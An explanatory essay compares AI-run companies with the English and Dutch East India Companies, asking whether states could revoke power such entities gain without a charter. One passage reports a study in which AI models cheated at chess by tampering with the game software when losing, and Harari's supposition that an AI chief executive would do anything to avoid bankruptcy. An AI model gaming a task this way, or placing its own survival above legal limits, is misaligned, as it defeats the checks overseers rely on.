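# Would AI-run entities hold powers granted by a state, or gain power without any grant?

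## What is the difference between delegated and accumulated power?

A chartered company was a trading company that a state created by issuing a document called a charter. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, a few of these companies came to rule large territories in Asia, with their own armies, judges and tax collectors. The best known are the English East India Company and its Dutch rival, which the British and Dutch states eventually took over. In June 2026, Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both used the Dutch company's history to argue about artificial intelligence. Milei wanted to let AI systems run companies with no human in charge, and Harari thought this was dangerous.

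In a *Financial Times* article on 4 June, Milei proposed a new legal category, the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would run entirely (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina*, 2026). He had already sent a companies bill along these lines to the Argentine Congress. His model was the Dutch East India Company, which he credited with introducing limited liability, the rule that investors can lose no more than they put in. He hoped Buenos Aires would become for AI what Amsterdam had been for sailing ships.

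Harari answered four days later. *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (Harari, 2026), the Italian version of his column, moved the scene from Amsterdam to Jayakarta, now Jakarta. The Dutch company seized the port in 1619, burned it, and built Batavia there as the headquarters of an Asian empire. Historians use the term company-state for a private company that governs people for the benefit of its shareholders. Harari worried about legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. He thought a country that gave it to AI systems risked becoming "not a company state, but an AI state", in the English wording that The Irish Times quoted in *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought*.

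Harari did not mention the Dutch East India Company's charter. In his official reply of 18 June, which the Presidencia de la Nación published as *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei objected that the company had "possessed sovereign powers delegated by the State". It administered territory, used military force and concluded treaties. He argued that an AI-run company would have none of these powers, and that the law could dissolve it or seize its assets. On Milei's account, then, the state that granted the powers is to blame for what happened in Batavia.

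Milei is right that there is no charter, but its absence is not obviously reassuring. A state that authorises a company to rule can withdraw that authorisation, but it would have nothing similar to withdraw from a company that became just as powerful in some other way. Milei thinks no company could do so, because companies have to compete, AI will make it easier for small firms to enter markets, and only governments hold a monopoly of power. Whether the lack of a charter is reassuring depends heavily on this economic prediction.

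### AI firms and AI-run entities

An AI-run entity is a company or other organisation in which AI systems make most of the decisions, whoever owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit this definition because people direct them, even though they make AI. Many comparisons between AI and the chartered companies are about the firms that make AI. The Irish Times, for instance, linked the Dutch company to the oil companies and then to the firms now competing to build AI. Such comparisons may be sound, but they concern human directors, whom courts can summon and imprison.

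Harari's case depends on that difference. A human chief executive fears bankruptcy for the company but fears prison more. An AI chief executive would have only bankruptcy to fear, and Harari supposes that it would do anything to avoid it. Milei draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If bankruptcy is death to an AI, he argues, it has more to lose than a human manager and will keep well within the law. Neither offers evidence about companies. The closest evidence is a study Harari cites from Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek played chess against a strong program. The models often cheated when they were losing, by tampering with the game's software. This counts against Milei's hope that the threat of losing makes an AI careful, though a chess game is very different from a company facing liquidation.

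A company that makes AI and a company run by AI can also exist side by side. In *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI, Mark Brakel (2026) points out that the law now treats AI systems as tools and holds their makers responsible. Brakel argues that with AI personhood, a firm could set up a separate AI entity to take risks the firm would not take itself, and let that entity fail when things went wrong, which would shield the firm. A maker could also become an AI-run entity by handing more and more of its management to its own models. Its name and owners would stay the same, and outsiders might not be able to tell when the change had happened.

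Brakel calls the Dutch company the first modern case of corporate personhood, which is doubtful because the English company had become a corporation two years earlier. Unlike Harari, he uses the Dutch company to contrast its pace with that of AI. The company could act only as fast as its human officers, whereas an AI system can make thousands of copies of itself. This matters for any control that works by periodic review. According to Parliament's own history, *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, Parliament extended the English company's charter for only twenty years at a time. That interval may have been tolerable when orders to India went by sailing ship, but it could be too long for AI systems.

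### What a charter conferred

A grant is an act by which a state gives a legal power to someone who would not otherwise have it. A charter makes a grant to a named body, often for a fixed term and on conditions. The Dutch East India Company's charter of 20 March 1602 ran for twenty-one years (Reynders and Gerritsen 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). During that time, nobody else could sail from the Dutch Republic to Asia, around the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan, on pain of losing ship and cargo. The company could also build forts, appoint governors and judges, and keep soldiers in the same region. In return, it owed 25,000 pounds to the States General, the republic's governing assembly, which invested the money in the company.

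The company's powers to govern were delegated. It held them under a grant and exercised them on the grantor's authority. Its agents made agreements with Asian rulers "in the name of the States General". Its governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company, and the company had to send the names of its governors and officers home for approval.

A state could also create a company and protect it from competitors without making it a government. Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 made the London merchants "one body corporate and politick", able to outlive its members, and gave them a monopoly of English trade with the East for fifteen years. But *The Rise of the Company-State* notes that the English company lacked the Dutch company's explicit powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy.

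Accumulated power is the practical ability to shape what others do that comes from property, contracts, dependence or influence rather than from a grant. The Dutch company had this too. Its charter shut out other Dutch merchants, but the States General had no authority over the English, the Portuguese or the traders of Makassar, so it could not give the company a monopoly against them. In the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, the historian F.S. Gaastra describes how the company created that monopoly itself. It conquered the Banda islands, which gave it the world's nutmeg and mace. It destroyed clove trees across the Moluccas until the crop was concentrated on Ambon. In 1667 it captured Makassar, the last port where merchants could buy cloves from anyone else. Buyers then depended on a single seller, which gave the company power that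 its charter had not granted.

The charter authorised the soldiers who did the conquering, so delegated and accumulated power were mixed from early on. Most real cases are probably like this. The useful question about a powerful company is which abilities it would lose if the state cancelled every document it had ever issued to the company.

The English East India Company is the standard case of a state taking such power back. For a century and a half after 1600 it was mainly a trading business, though an armed one. In 1757 its army won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal, one of the richest regions in Asia, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The company kept expanding, and at its peak its armies numbered about 260,000 men, twice the size of the British Army at some points. A large rebellion against its rule broke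 out in 1857, and the next year Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown. The company dissolved in June 1874 under the *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873*.

### What revocation ends

Revocation is the legal act of ending a grant. Suppose a landlord hires an agent to let a block of flats. The agent now has legal power, which is the ability to change other people's legal position. By signing a lease, he can bind the landlord and give a stranger the rights of a tenant. If the landlord dismisses him, new leases he signs no longer bind the landlord once everyone has heard. But the agent still has the keys, the list of tenants and the password to the rent account, and some tenants will keep paying him out of habit. Dismissal doesn't remove this practical power, the ability to make things happen, so the landlord also has to change the locks.

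Parliament's wording in 1858 covered both delegated and accumulated power. Under the first section of *An Act for the better Government of India*, the powers of government "shall cease to be vested in or exercised by" the East India Company. Parliament could end the Company's legal right to those powers just by passing the Act. To stop the Company from exercising them, Parliament also needed clerks, officers and soldiers to take orders from someone else, so the Act moved the Company's head-office staff into the service of a government minister, the Secretary of State.

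The Dutch East India Company lost its practical power before it lost its charter. War with Britain from 1780 ruined its credit, and it survived only with government support. After the French invasion, a new republic forced the directors to resign in early 1796 and put a committee in charge. The state did not revoke the charter until 1 January 1800, almost four years later.

Revoking a grant returns the power to whoever gave it, but does not necessarily free the people who live under it. This is easy to miss in Harari's account, which goes from the founding of Batavia straight to Indonesian independence in the late 1940s. In between, the Dutch state took over the company's possessions, and Indonesians lived under Dutch rule for most of another century and a half. Indians likewise passed from company rule to rule by the British Crown.

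### The argument from the missing charter

The difference between the chartered companies and AI-run entities can now be put as an argument:

1. The chartered companies' powers came from the state.
2. What a state grants, it can revoke.
3. AI-run entities could gain similar power without a grant.
4. So, against AI-run entities, the state would lack the power to revoke.

The chartered company is like the agent a landlord appoints for a block of flats. The AI-run entity is more like a neighbour who owns the building's boiler. The landlord didn't appoint the neighbour, so he can't dismiss him.

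The East India Company is the hard case for the claim that the companies' powers came from the state. Its charter of 1600 gave it no explicit right to make war, and the *diwani* came from a Mughal emperor. If the Company did not hold its power by state grant, it looks much more like the neighbour than the agent, and the precedent might fit AI-run entities better than Milei allows.

As a point of law, a state can revoke what it has granted almost by definition, but it may choose not to. The Dutch charter entitled shareholders to their money back after ten years, but the directors never paid it, and the States General backed them. When the charter came up for renewal, towns and provinces bargained for privileges, and Gaastra finds no real criticism of the company in those debates even late in the eighteenth century. The British takeover of 1858 is a better test of the premise, because there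 a state did use its power. The open question is how much the takeover depended on the charter and how much on the British company's debts, the rebellion and the army.

The premise about AI-run entities is the most doubtful, and it depends on what counts as a grant. Anyone can form an ordinary company by filing the right papers, but its legal personhood still comes from the law, and Milei's reply to Harari assumes that the state can take it away. If company law is a grant, an AI-run company would have one from the day it registered. It might need further permissions to do business, each of which some authority could withdraw. Governments might also hand public powers to AI systems directly, and those powers would be delegated just as the Dutch company's were. But ownership, contracts, customers' dependence and political influence might add up to power that no permission covers. Milei partly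 concedes this. According to the Buenos Aires Herald article *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he suggested that autonomous AI organisations could emerge without legal recognition and would then be harder to regulate. He meant this as a reason to recognise them, but it also implies that an AI organisation could operate with no grant of personhood, though not that it would become powerful.

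Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that a state cannot remove this kind of power by revoking a grant. The state can still tax, prosecute, break up or confiscate, as it has done to people and companies that never held a charter. It can also sue the entity or find another source for what the entity provides. The argument does not settle whether such remedies would be enough against an entity on which the state had come to depend.

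## Did the East India Company hold its power by state grant?

The English state gave the East India Company its legal existence, its monopoly and its permission to keep an army, but the Company took Bengal by force. It then obtained the right to the province's taxes from the Mughal emperor, over whom no English king or Parliament had authority. Courtenay Ilbert, in *The Government of India* (1898), traced British authority in India to a "twofold source", partly the Crown and Parliament and partly the emperor and other Indian rulers.

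The East India Company, the best known of the chartered companies, got only some of its powers from the state. From the 1680s onwards, lawyers, ministers and the Company's own directors disagreed about whether those powers mattered more than the ones it gained in other ways.

### What the English charters granted

The Crown handed over powers piecemeal. The table sets the main English grants beside what the Company acquired in other ways.

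| Year | What the Company acquired | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | A monopoly of English trade with the East; power to make laws for its own business and staff, within the limits of English law | Elizabeth I |
| 1615 | Martial law on its voyages, with a jury in capital cases | James I |
| 1661 | Command of its forts; judges for everyone living under its governors; warships and men; war and peace with non-Christian peoples | Charles II |
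| 1669 | The port and island of Bombay, for a rent of £10 a year | Charles II |
| 1677 | A mint at Bombay | Charles II |
| 1683 | Power to raise troops and use martial law on land | Charles II |
| 1717 | A licence to trade in Mughal territory | Emperor Farrukhsiyar |
| 1757 | Control of Bengal | Victory at Plassey |
| 1765 | The *diwani*, or revenue rights, of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa | Emperor Shah Alam II |

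Charles II received Bombay from Portugal as part of his wife's dowry and granted it to the Company. That grant was the first of the Company's charters to mention sovereignty, according to Swati Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), a study of the Company's archives. In 1687 the Company issued a charter of its own to set up a town council at Madras. James II's cabinet discussed whether the document should carry the royal seal or the Company's. The Company's governor favored the Company's seal, arguing that men in India who held a commission directly from the king would become too haughty to manage.

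The Crown kept some control on paper. The 1683 charter reserved to the king the sovereign right over the Company's forts and the power to make war and peace whenever he chose to intervene. Elizabeth's charter allowed her to cancel it early, with two years' notice, if the trade did not profit the realm. James I made the grant perpetual in 1609, but the Crown could still end it with three years' notice and proof that the trade injured the nation.

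The directors thought the Company needed local revenue as well as a charter. In a resolution of 1689 they explained that this revenue "must make us a nation in India". Without it they would be only "a great number of interlopers, united by His Majesty's royal charter", able to trade only where nobody powerful wanted to stop them. Interlopers were merchants who traded to Asia without the Company's licence. The charter could keep other Englishmen out of the trade, but it did nothing to stop an Indian ruler with an army from expelling the Company, so the directors wanted taxes and soldiers too.

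### Grants from Indian rulers

The Company also obtained permissions in India. *The Company-State* (Stern 2011) describes an embassy that left Patna for the Mughal court in 1715 with 160 wagons of presents and stores. Its leader, John Surman, asked the emperor, Farrukhsiyar, to confirm the Company's right to mint rupees at Madras and its control of the towns around Calcutta. He later asked for the right to punish Mughal subjects who committed crimes within the Company's jurisdiction in Bengal. Farrukhsiyar issued a *farman*, an imperial order, in 1717. According to tradition, he did so because the embassy's surgeon had cured him of an illness.

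These Indian grants were also useful to the Company in England. In the seventeenth century the directors told their staff to take any *farman* in the name of the English East India Company only, and not of the English nation, which let them claim that jurisdiction in Asia belonged to the Company rather than to the king. The Company could cite either its English or its Indian grants, depending on which suited the dispute.

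The *diwani* was also an imperial grant, but by 1765 the emperor was no longer the stronger party. Shah Alam granted it the year after the Battle of Baxar, where the Company's army had beaten an alliance that included him. Robert Clive, the Company's governor in Bengal, argued that year that the Company must "become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name". (A nabob, or nawab, was a provincial governor of the empire.) Ilbert calls the *diwani* a "fiction of a grant". The Company now received the revenues and paid the army. A nawab with no real power kept the criminal courts, and Indian officials went on collecting the taxes until 1772.

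The Company wanted the fiction partly because of other Europeans. Clive had already told the directors to keep a nominal nawab in Bengal while taking all the revenue, because foreign merchants might take offence at an English company that openly called itself the ruler. If they refused to recognise its rule, some revenue might be lost.

It is hard to say who could have revoked the *diwani*. The emperor presumably had the legal right, but he had no means of enforcing a revocation. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general of Bengal, wrote in 1784 that the emperor's authority was like a "splendid bubble" that the slightest opposition might burst. The British Parliament had at least some of the means, but it had not made the grant.

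### Could the Crown take its own grants back?

In a passage that Srivastava quotes, Stern writes that even the English grants "could not simply be revoked by either the crown or parliament", because people in the seventeenth century did not think of government as one thing that a state either held or lent out. Historians call the older idea layered sovereignty. Scott Carrière, writing on the company colonies of Newfoundland, describes it as a bundle of separate privileges that rulers delegated to others. Towns, guilds and universities all held some of them. Peers (2012), in a review of Stern's book, notes its comparison with lords of the manor, who held courts and fined people on their own estates. On this view, the Company could rule Bombay while remaining a subject in London without contradiction.

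The notice clauses only partly fit this picture. A king could lawfully end the charter, but only after three years' notice and only if he showed that the trade did harm. Much of Stern's claim therefore depends on the word "simply".

In *East India Company v. Sandys* (1683-84), a court had to consider where the Company's rights came from. The Company had the Admiralty stop a ship on the Thames belonging to Thomas Sandys, an unlicensed trader, and took him to court. He freely admitted that he was planning to sail east, but argued that the Company's charter was void because it created a monopoly. The Company answered that it, not the Crown, had maintained the forts, forces and diplomacy in Asia that made the trade possible. Sandys's lawyers replied that this made the Company "a sort of republic for the management of trade", and that the English constitution had no place for one.

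The judges found for the Company on the ground that the king alone had power over this trade, as he had over war and peace, which makes the Company's rights wholly delegated. But the judgment ended with a different argument, citing the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. The Company had possessed the trade for nearly a hundred years, and "possession will in time give a right". Such a right does not depend on a royal grant. The judges did not need this point to decide the case and may have given it little weight, but it is close to what the Company's defenders would say about Bengal ninety years later.

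The main ground of the judgment did not last long. The Company had another ship, the *Redbridge*, detained on the Thames because it believed the ship was bound for Asia. In January 1694 the Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade to the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament prohibited it. If so, the king had been granting a monopoly that only Parliament could grant.

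Events in the same decade are better evidence about revocation than the legal theory. In 1691 the Commons wanted to reform the Company, but its leading figure, Sir Josiah Child, refused the terms. The Commons then asked the king to give the three years' warning. The Company later forfeited its charter because it forgot to pay a new tax on joint-stock companies. Child got the charter back in 1693 with the help of lavish bribes. In 1698 Parliament authorised a rival company in return for a £2 million loan to the state, and gave the new company the exclusive trade from 1701.

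After Parliament reassigned the legal monopoly to a rival company, the old Company bought £315,000 of the loan that funded the rival and obtained a private Act that kept it in being. It already had the capital and the establishments in Asia that the trade needed, which the new company lacked. Ilbert judges that the new company's privileges were "of no real value" to it. The two agreed to combine in 1702, and the old Company surrendered its charters in 1709 as part of its merger into the new one.

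### Who owned Bengal?

The nawab of Bengal captured Calcutta in 1756. Clive's troops and a squadron of royal ships recovered it early in 1757, and the government then had to decide how to divide the plunder. The Crown's law officers implied that there had legally been two wars at once, the king's and the Company's.

Land raised a similar problem. In an opinion of the same year, the attorney general, Charles Pratt, and the solicitor general, Charles Yorke, advised that conquered land belonged to the Crown, so the Company could hold it only if the king granted it. They considered land granted by an Indian ruler to be the Company's property without any royal document, although the king remained sovereign over the English people who settled there.

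George II's charter of 1758 followed the rule on conquest. It gave the Company power to return or dispose of territory it had conquered from Indian princes when it made peace with them, a permission it would have needed only if the territory belonged to the king. The other half of the opinion gave the Company a good reason to describe anything it won in future as a gift. The *diwani* had features of both conquest and gift, because the Company's army had made the grant possible but it still came from an Indian ruler.

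News of the *diwani* led the shareholders to override the directors and raise their dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766, and then to 12½ per cent. In November 1766 the Commons appointed a committee to look into the Company's revenues. The directors argued that the taxes of Bengal were separate from trading profits and that the government had no claim to a share. The elder William Pitt, by then Lord Chatham, held that Bengal belonged to the Crown. Parliament's investigators could not settle the dispute from English documents alone. The *Report from the select committee*, by a Commons committee, put off describing the Company's constitution, which would have required examining every charter and Act, and turned to the powers that the Company claimed in Bengal under grants from Indian princes.

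Nobody settled whether the Company held its power by state grant. Legislation in 1767 required the Company to pay the government £400,000 a year for two years and let it keep its territory and revenues for that period. In 1769 Parliament extended the arrangement for five more years. Ilbert sees this as the state asserting its right to control Indian territory. It also looks like an agreement to avoid the question, since the Company could regard the money as the price of being left alone, while ministers could treat it as rent.

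In 1772 the Company was £1,293,000 short of what it owed over the next three months, and it asked the prime minister, Lord North, for a loan. This gave its critics in Parliament a chance to act, and the Commons passed by a wide margin John Burgoyne's motion that all territory acquired by subjects belonged to the Crown. A resolution of 1773 extended this claim to the Company's army, treaties and money, and declared that its "military and civil powers" belonged "of right" to the state. The directors replied that they would rather refuse the loan than accept such terms. North then chose not to press the argument about who owned Bengal. The *East India Company Act 1793* renewed the charter and still left the territory in the Company's possession for a further term.

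In these resolutions Parliament was claiming power it had not granted. It could not argue that it was taking back the right to tax Bengal, because it had never held that right. Its case was that the conquerors were British subjects, and a subject could not acquire a country for himself. Edmund Burke said something similar when he prosecuted Hastings before the House of Lords from 1788. He argued that the Company was sovereign towards the people it ruled but subordinate to the power from which it held its trust.

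This weakens the argument from the missing charter. A state can claim a power it did not grant if it has authority over whoever holds that power. The British state had that authority because the Company's directors met in London and needed the state's money. A government could make a similar claim against an AI-run entity whose owners and property were in its country. The claim would be much harder to make against an entity that was not subject to any state, or whose property was mostly abroad.

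But the resolutions did not change who governed Bengal. Parliament got its £400,000 a year by bargaining, and it got a chance to increase its oversight when the Company ran out of cash. A richer company could have ignored the resolutions for longer.

### What the directors said about their rights

Srivastava asked whether the Company believed it held power from the state or in its own right. She used the records of all 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795.

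She could not just search for the word "sovereignty", because the term was not yet well established. From the minutes, she concluded that directors usually claimed sovereignty in the language of rights. She then counted each time the Company's sovereignty, in this wider sense, was on the agenda of a directors' meeting from 1750 to 1775. The yearly count rises in 1753 and 1765, around peace agreements with the French; in 1761, around one with the Dutch; and again from 1765 to 1767, after the *diwani*. It peaks in 1773, when Parliament passed an Act to regulate the Company.

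She concludes that the Company went from claiming a delegated privilege to claiming a right of its own, and that war caused the change. To make peace with a foreign power, the directors had to say what they held and what they were prepared to give up, and this led them to think of the Company's holdings as their own. She compares two petitions to Parliament. In 1698 the directors complained that a rival company would infringe their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In the dispute with North they spoke only of rights, which they called "sacred". Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country", and did not mention any delegation.

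In a less dramatic but probably more telling episode from the same year, the government wanted the commander of a royal ship bound for India to have a vote on the Company's councils there. In the minutes, the question was "the powers it may be proper for the company to give the crown". At least for this purpose, then, the Crown was asking the Company for a grant of power in India. The directors refused the commander a vote on war and peace, but let him join the deliberations on those two subjects only when the king's own forces were involved.

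The count of agenda items does not fully support this. It records how often a subject came up, which is weak evidence of what the directors believed or how much power they had. Even a board that regarded all its powers as a loan from the state would have talked about its rights constantly in 1773, when Parliament was debating whether to take them away. The yearly series also begins in 1750, so it cannot show a change from the seventeenth century. Srivastava relies on the wording of particular documents to show that change.

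The directors' wording doesn't fit Srivastava's argument neatly. During the fight with North, they appealed to the law and to the nation's "public faith", as people do when they want a government to keep a promise. In 1783, in a petition against a later bill, they again complained about the loss of their "rights and privileges". Srivastava accepts that their claim still rested on the charter, but she thinks they no longer saw the charter's authority as coming only from Crown or Parliament. She may be right, but the directors may also have been using every argument available, as petitioners tend to do when they are about to lose something.

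Hastings is the clearest example in her material of someone who traced the power to a source other than an English grant. In a statement that Burke read aloud at the trial, Hastings said he was too little of a lawyer to know whether an Act of Parliament had delegated to him the powers he had used over Benares, a state on the Ganges that had been ceded to the Company. He maintained that the Company's rights there came from "the law, custom, and usage of the Mogul empire". He was defending himself, though, and he had compared the emperor's authority to a bubble. Burke replied that no legitimate government had ever delegated absolute power to anyone. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, which Burke blamed on corruption and the Company's friends in Parliament.

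### The case for the charter

Nearly all of this is compatible with the view that the charter mattered most. In the Company's early years, a royal charter was the only way to obtain legal personality in England, as Kaja (2026) points out in a study of corporate purpose. Such charters routinely imposed obligations to the public and included clauses on revocation or expropriation. Without its charter, the Company could not have sued Sandys, because it would have had no legal personality. It would also have had to compete with every other English merchant who could afford a ship.

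The Company also needed the state to recruit and fight. The grant of Bombay let it enlist the king's soldiers there who were willing to serve, and they became its first European regiment. When it began to keep a larger army in the 1750s, it needed an Act of Parliament to punish mutiny and desertion. Peers notes that pirates and rivals at sea quickly exhausted the Company's resources, and that it gave up some of its autonomy in return for help from the Admiralty. Royal ships helped it recover Calcutta a few months before Plassey. On this reading, the conquest of Bengal was an achievement of the British state, though it was formally the Company's.

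It is a good argument, and neither Stern nor Srivastava has evidence that the Company could have managed without the state. But it shows only that the charter was necessary for acquiring Bengal, and a necessary permission is not always the source of what someone gains by using it. A trawler owner needs a licence to fish, but the licensing office does not give him the fish, and he keeps his catch if it cancels the licence. The Company's gains were more lasting than his, because the revenues of Bengal came in every year and helped to pay for the army that secured them.

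If, in 1770, the British state had cancelled every document it had issued to the Company, the Company would have lost its monopoly, its standing in English courts and its legal authority over British soldiers, and its sales in London would have been open to challenge. At first it would have kept its forts, its Indian troops and the officials collecting taxes in Bengal under the emperor's grant. How long it could have kept them without British officers and money from London is a guess, but a few years seems more likely than a few decades, especially with the French ready to take advantage. The Company still needed a great deal from Britain, and the charter mattered most for those needs.

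### A charter that came afterwards

The East India Company had its charter before it had territory, but the Royal Niger Company, in what is now Nigeria, acquired territory first. The businessman George Goldie formed it in 1879, under another name, by merging several British firms that traded on the lower Niger. He asked for a charter in 1881, but Gladstone's government refused, partly because it feared conflict with other European powers and partly because the firm had too little capital to run a colony.

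Goldie went ahead without a charter. He raised more money, opened about thirty trading posts and fought a two-year price war against two French companies and a British one. By October 1884 he had bought out all three. The firm also made more than 400 treaties with local leaders, which obliged their people to trade only with it or through its agents. At the Berlin Conference of 1884-85, where European governments negotiated over trade and territory in Africa, British diplomats used this monopoly to resist French and German demands to open the river to international trade. Goldie already had commercial control of the region when the firm received its charter in July 1886.

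The firm depended partly on the state before then. In 1879 a British warship helped it repel an attack on its post at Onitsha. But it did not need a charter to exist, because by that time anyone in Britain could form a company by registering it. It had become dominant through purchases, prices and exclusive contracts, and an AI-run company could use all of those methods. If such a company ever received public powers, it seems more likely that a government would grant them to a business it already found useful, as on the Niger, than at the company's founding, as with the East India Company.

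The British government revoked the Royal Niger Company's charter in 1899 and paid it £865,000 for its territories. The company dropped "Royal" from its name and went on trading. It later became part of Unilever, and its successor remained a subsidiary until 1987.

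## What did the charter contribute when Parliament took the power back?

When Parliament took India away from the East India Company in 1858, the charter helped mostly by making the transfer orderly. It was not about to expire, because in 1853 Parliament had let the Company go on governing indefinitely. Parliament ended that arrangement by passing a new Act. In 1783, the charter had helped the Company resist a similar plan.

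By this time "the charter" meant more than the one William III had issued in 1698, though the Company's lawyers still relied on that document. Parliament had extended and altered the Company's privileges in a long series of Acts, and people called each extension a renewal of the charter. The legal basis of Company rule changed considerably over the course of these Acts.

### The Acts of 1784 to 1858

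Pitt's India Act of 1784 came eleven years after the Commons claimed the Company's conquests for the state. It still left the Company in possession of them, but put ministers above the directors. *Pitt's India Act, 1784*, an entry in Banglapedia, the national encyclopedia of Bangladesh, describes a Board of Control of up to six parliamentarians under a senior member of the cabinet. The Board could direct and supervise the affairs of the Company's territories.

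Nine years later, Parliament still had not settled who owned those territories. The *East India Company Act 1793* reserved the claims of both "the Publick" and the Company. It extended the Company's monopoly for twenty years from March 1794 and let the Company keep its Indian territories for the same term. After that, Parliament could end the monopoly by giving three years' notice. The government of Bengal therefore came up for renewal together with a trading privilege. The Company also had to pay the salaries of the Board that supervised it and record them as a commercial expense.

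In the preamble to the Act of 1813, Parliament declared the Crown's sovereignty over British India. It let the Company keep its territories for a further term "without prejudice to the undoubted sovereignty of the Crown", and protected any claim the Company might have to "rights, franchises, or immunities". Parliament presented the Crown's sovereignty as something nobody had ever doubted, rather than transferring it from the Company, although the directors had disputed it with ministers in the 1760s and 1770s. But the Company accepted its new term under that wording, which would have made it awkward to dispute the Crown's sovereignty again later.

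In the same Act, Parliament opened trade with India to other British merchants and left the Company a monopoly only on tea and the China trade. The Company continued to govern India after losing its monopoly on trade there.

Parliament went much further in the *Government of India Act, 1833*. From 22 April 1834 the Company would hold its lands, revenues, goods and money in trust for the king, to be used for governing India. It gave up any right to profit from them except the dividend on its shares. A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, so this settled the old dispute about ownership in the Crown's favour. The trust covers the Company's property and revenues, while a separate clause leaves the territories under the Company's government until 30 April 1854. The Act is therefore slightly narrower than Ilbert's description, which has the Company holding its territorial possessions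 in trust.

The preamble recorded that the Company had agreed to put its rights and property at Parliament's disposal. The Company was in a poor position to refuse because the term it had received in 1813 was running out. Of these Acts, this one is the best evidence that an expiry date gave Parliament bargaining power. Parliament also stopped the Company from trading, which was the purpose for which Elizabeth I had created it, but let it keep governing India, which her charter had not mentioned.

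In 1853 Parliament dropped the fixed term. *An Act to provide for the Government of India* left the territories under the Company's government "until Parliament shall otherwise provide". The words "in trust for Her Majesty" now applied to the government of the territories themselves. The Queen would appoint three of the eighteen directors at first, and eventually six, whom the shareholders could not remove. Every director had to swear an oath to govern India in trust for the Crown.

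Five years later Parliament did provide otherwise. The preamble to the 1858 Act recited the trust and the open-ended tenure, and the Act then vested the territories and the powers of government in the Queen. Without that Act, the Company would have gone on governing India. The open-ended tenure had removed the next scheduled review, but it also left the Company without a fixed term that it could call a promise. If Parliament had granted another twenty years in 1853, the directors could have complained in 1858 that almost sixteen years remained.

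### What the charter supplied in 1858

A charter can give a state that wants its power back an occasion to reconsider the grant, a legal right to take back the power, a list of what has to be transferred, and a named body to transfer it from.

The rebellion was the occasion for the transfer in 1858. A speaker in *Government of India Committee*, from Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, recalled public surprise at the first rumours of it, which makes sense if people expected such changes only at a renewal. In its defence, the Company presented a petition in February. According to Hansard, the petition pointed out that Parliament had inquired carefully into the system at several renewals, most recently in 1853, and asked the Commons to make no change during the disturbances. Its writer was the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a senior official of the Company. As The Victorian Web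 summarises it, he dismissed as wishful thinking the idea that direct control would mean better government.

Earlier renewals, though, had given Parliament real occasions to examine the Company and set conditions. Ilbert notes that careful inquiries came before the Acts of 1813 and 1833. Hansard records that in 1813 the Company had to come to the Commons as a petitioner and account for its history, property, rights and obligations. Because it had to ask for more time, Parliament could attach conditions. Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* describes the Company as greatly diminished by 1853 and says this made the final transfer easy. That seems right about the law and the offices in London, but the British still had to fight a war to recover control in India.

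Parliament also had a legal title in 1858, but it rested more on the Acts of 1833 and 1853 than on the charter of 1698. An 1856 account of British India, reproduced by The Victorian Web, already described the Company as trustees for the Crown. The Queen used the same idea in her announcement to India in November 1858. The Calcutta Gazette's *Proclamation by the Queen in Council* describes the territories as "heretofore administered in trust for us". On that view, she was taking over the management of territories that were already hers.

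Ministers therefore did not have to prove that the Company had broken its charter. One opponent complained, in a speech recorded in Hansard, that the only grounds for the change were that the existing arrangements were inconvenient and harmful. Those would be weak grounds for confiscating a company's property, but they may be enough for replacing a trustee.

Parliament could have passed the Act without any trust, because it already had authority over British subjects. In 1833 it had expressly kept a "constantly existing right and power" to overrule the government in India, even during the fixed term. But the trust probably made the takeover cheaper. The Company received no payment for the territory in 1858. Its shareholders kept the dividend that Parliament had secured for them in 1833, but Parliament charged the dividend to the revenues of India, so Indian taxpayers went on paying it.

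The charter was less useful as a list of the Company's powers, because the Company's grants had never covered everything it did. The drafters of the 1858 Act used general words that took in every right the Company could have exercised over any territory if the Act had not passed, rather than setting out its powers one by one. They also kept in force all existing provisions "under Charter or otherwise", with readers to substitute the Secretary of State for the Company wherever it appeared. This saved Parliament from writing a complete constitution for India in one summer, and it worked because earlier Acts already described in detail how the Company's government was supposed to run.

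The charter's most important contribution was a single named body. The Company was a corporation with its own seal and account at the Bank of England, and its treaties, debts and lawsuits were in its name. Parliament could therefore transfer control of an empire to the Crown largely by changing the name of one party. The Bank had to transfer the Company's cash balance to a government account. The Secretary of State took the Company's place in pending lawsuits, and the Company's treaties became binding on the Queen. Its soldiers owed her the same service they had owed the Company, for the same pay and within the same territorial limits. Officials in India kept their posts as if she had appointed them. None of this guaranteed obedience, but obeying required no change in a soldier's pay or a clerk's duties.

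The Company's directors were to elect seven of the first fifteen members of the new government's council, which would advise the Secretary of State. If they refused, the Queen could choose seven directors herself.

The Company remained only as a body for paying dividends. It handed over its archives but kept its shareholder registers. The number of directors was to fall to six, and Parliament removed the part of their oath about governing India.

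### The charter as a shield

Seventy-five years earlier, the charter had been an obstacle. In November 1783 Charles James Fox, a leading minister in a coalition government, introduced a bill to transfer the management of the Company from its directors to new ones named in the bill. Opponents in the Commons called it an attack on "the chartered rights of men". The directors petitioned the House of Lords to stop the bill, as did the City of London, which also held privileges by charter. The Company's shareholders later thanked the corporations that had supported them.

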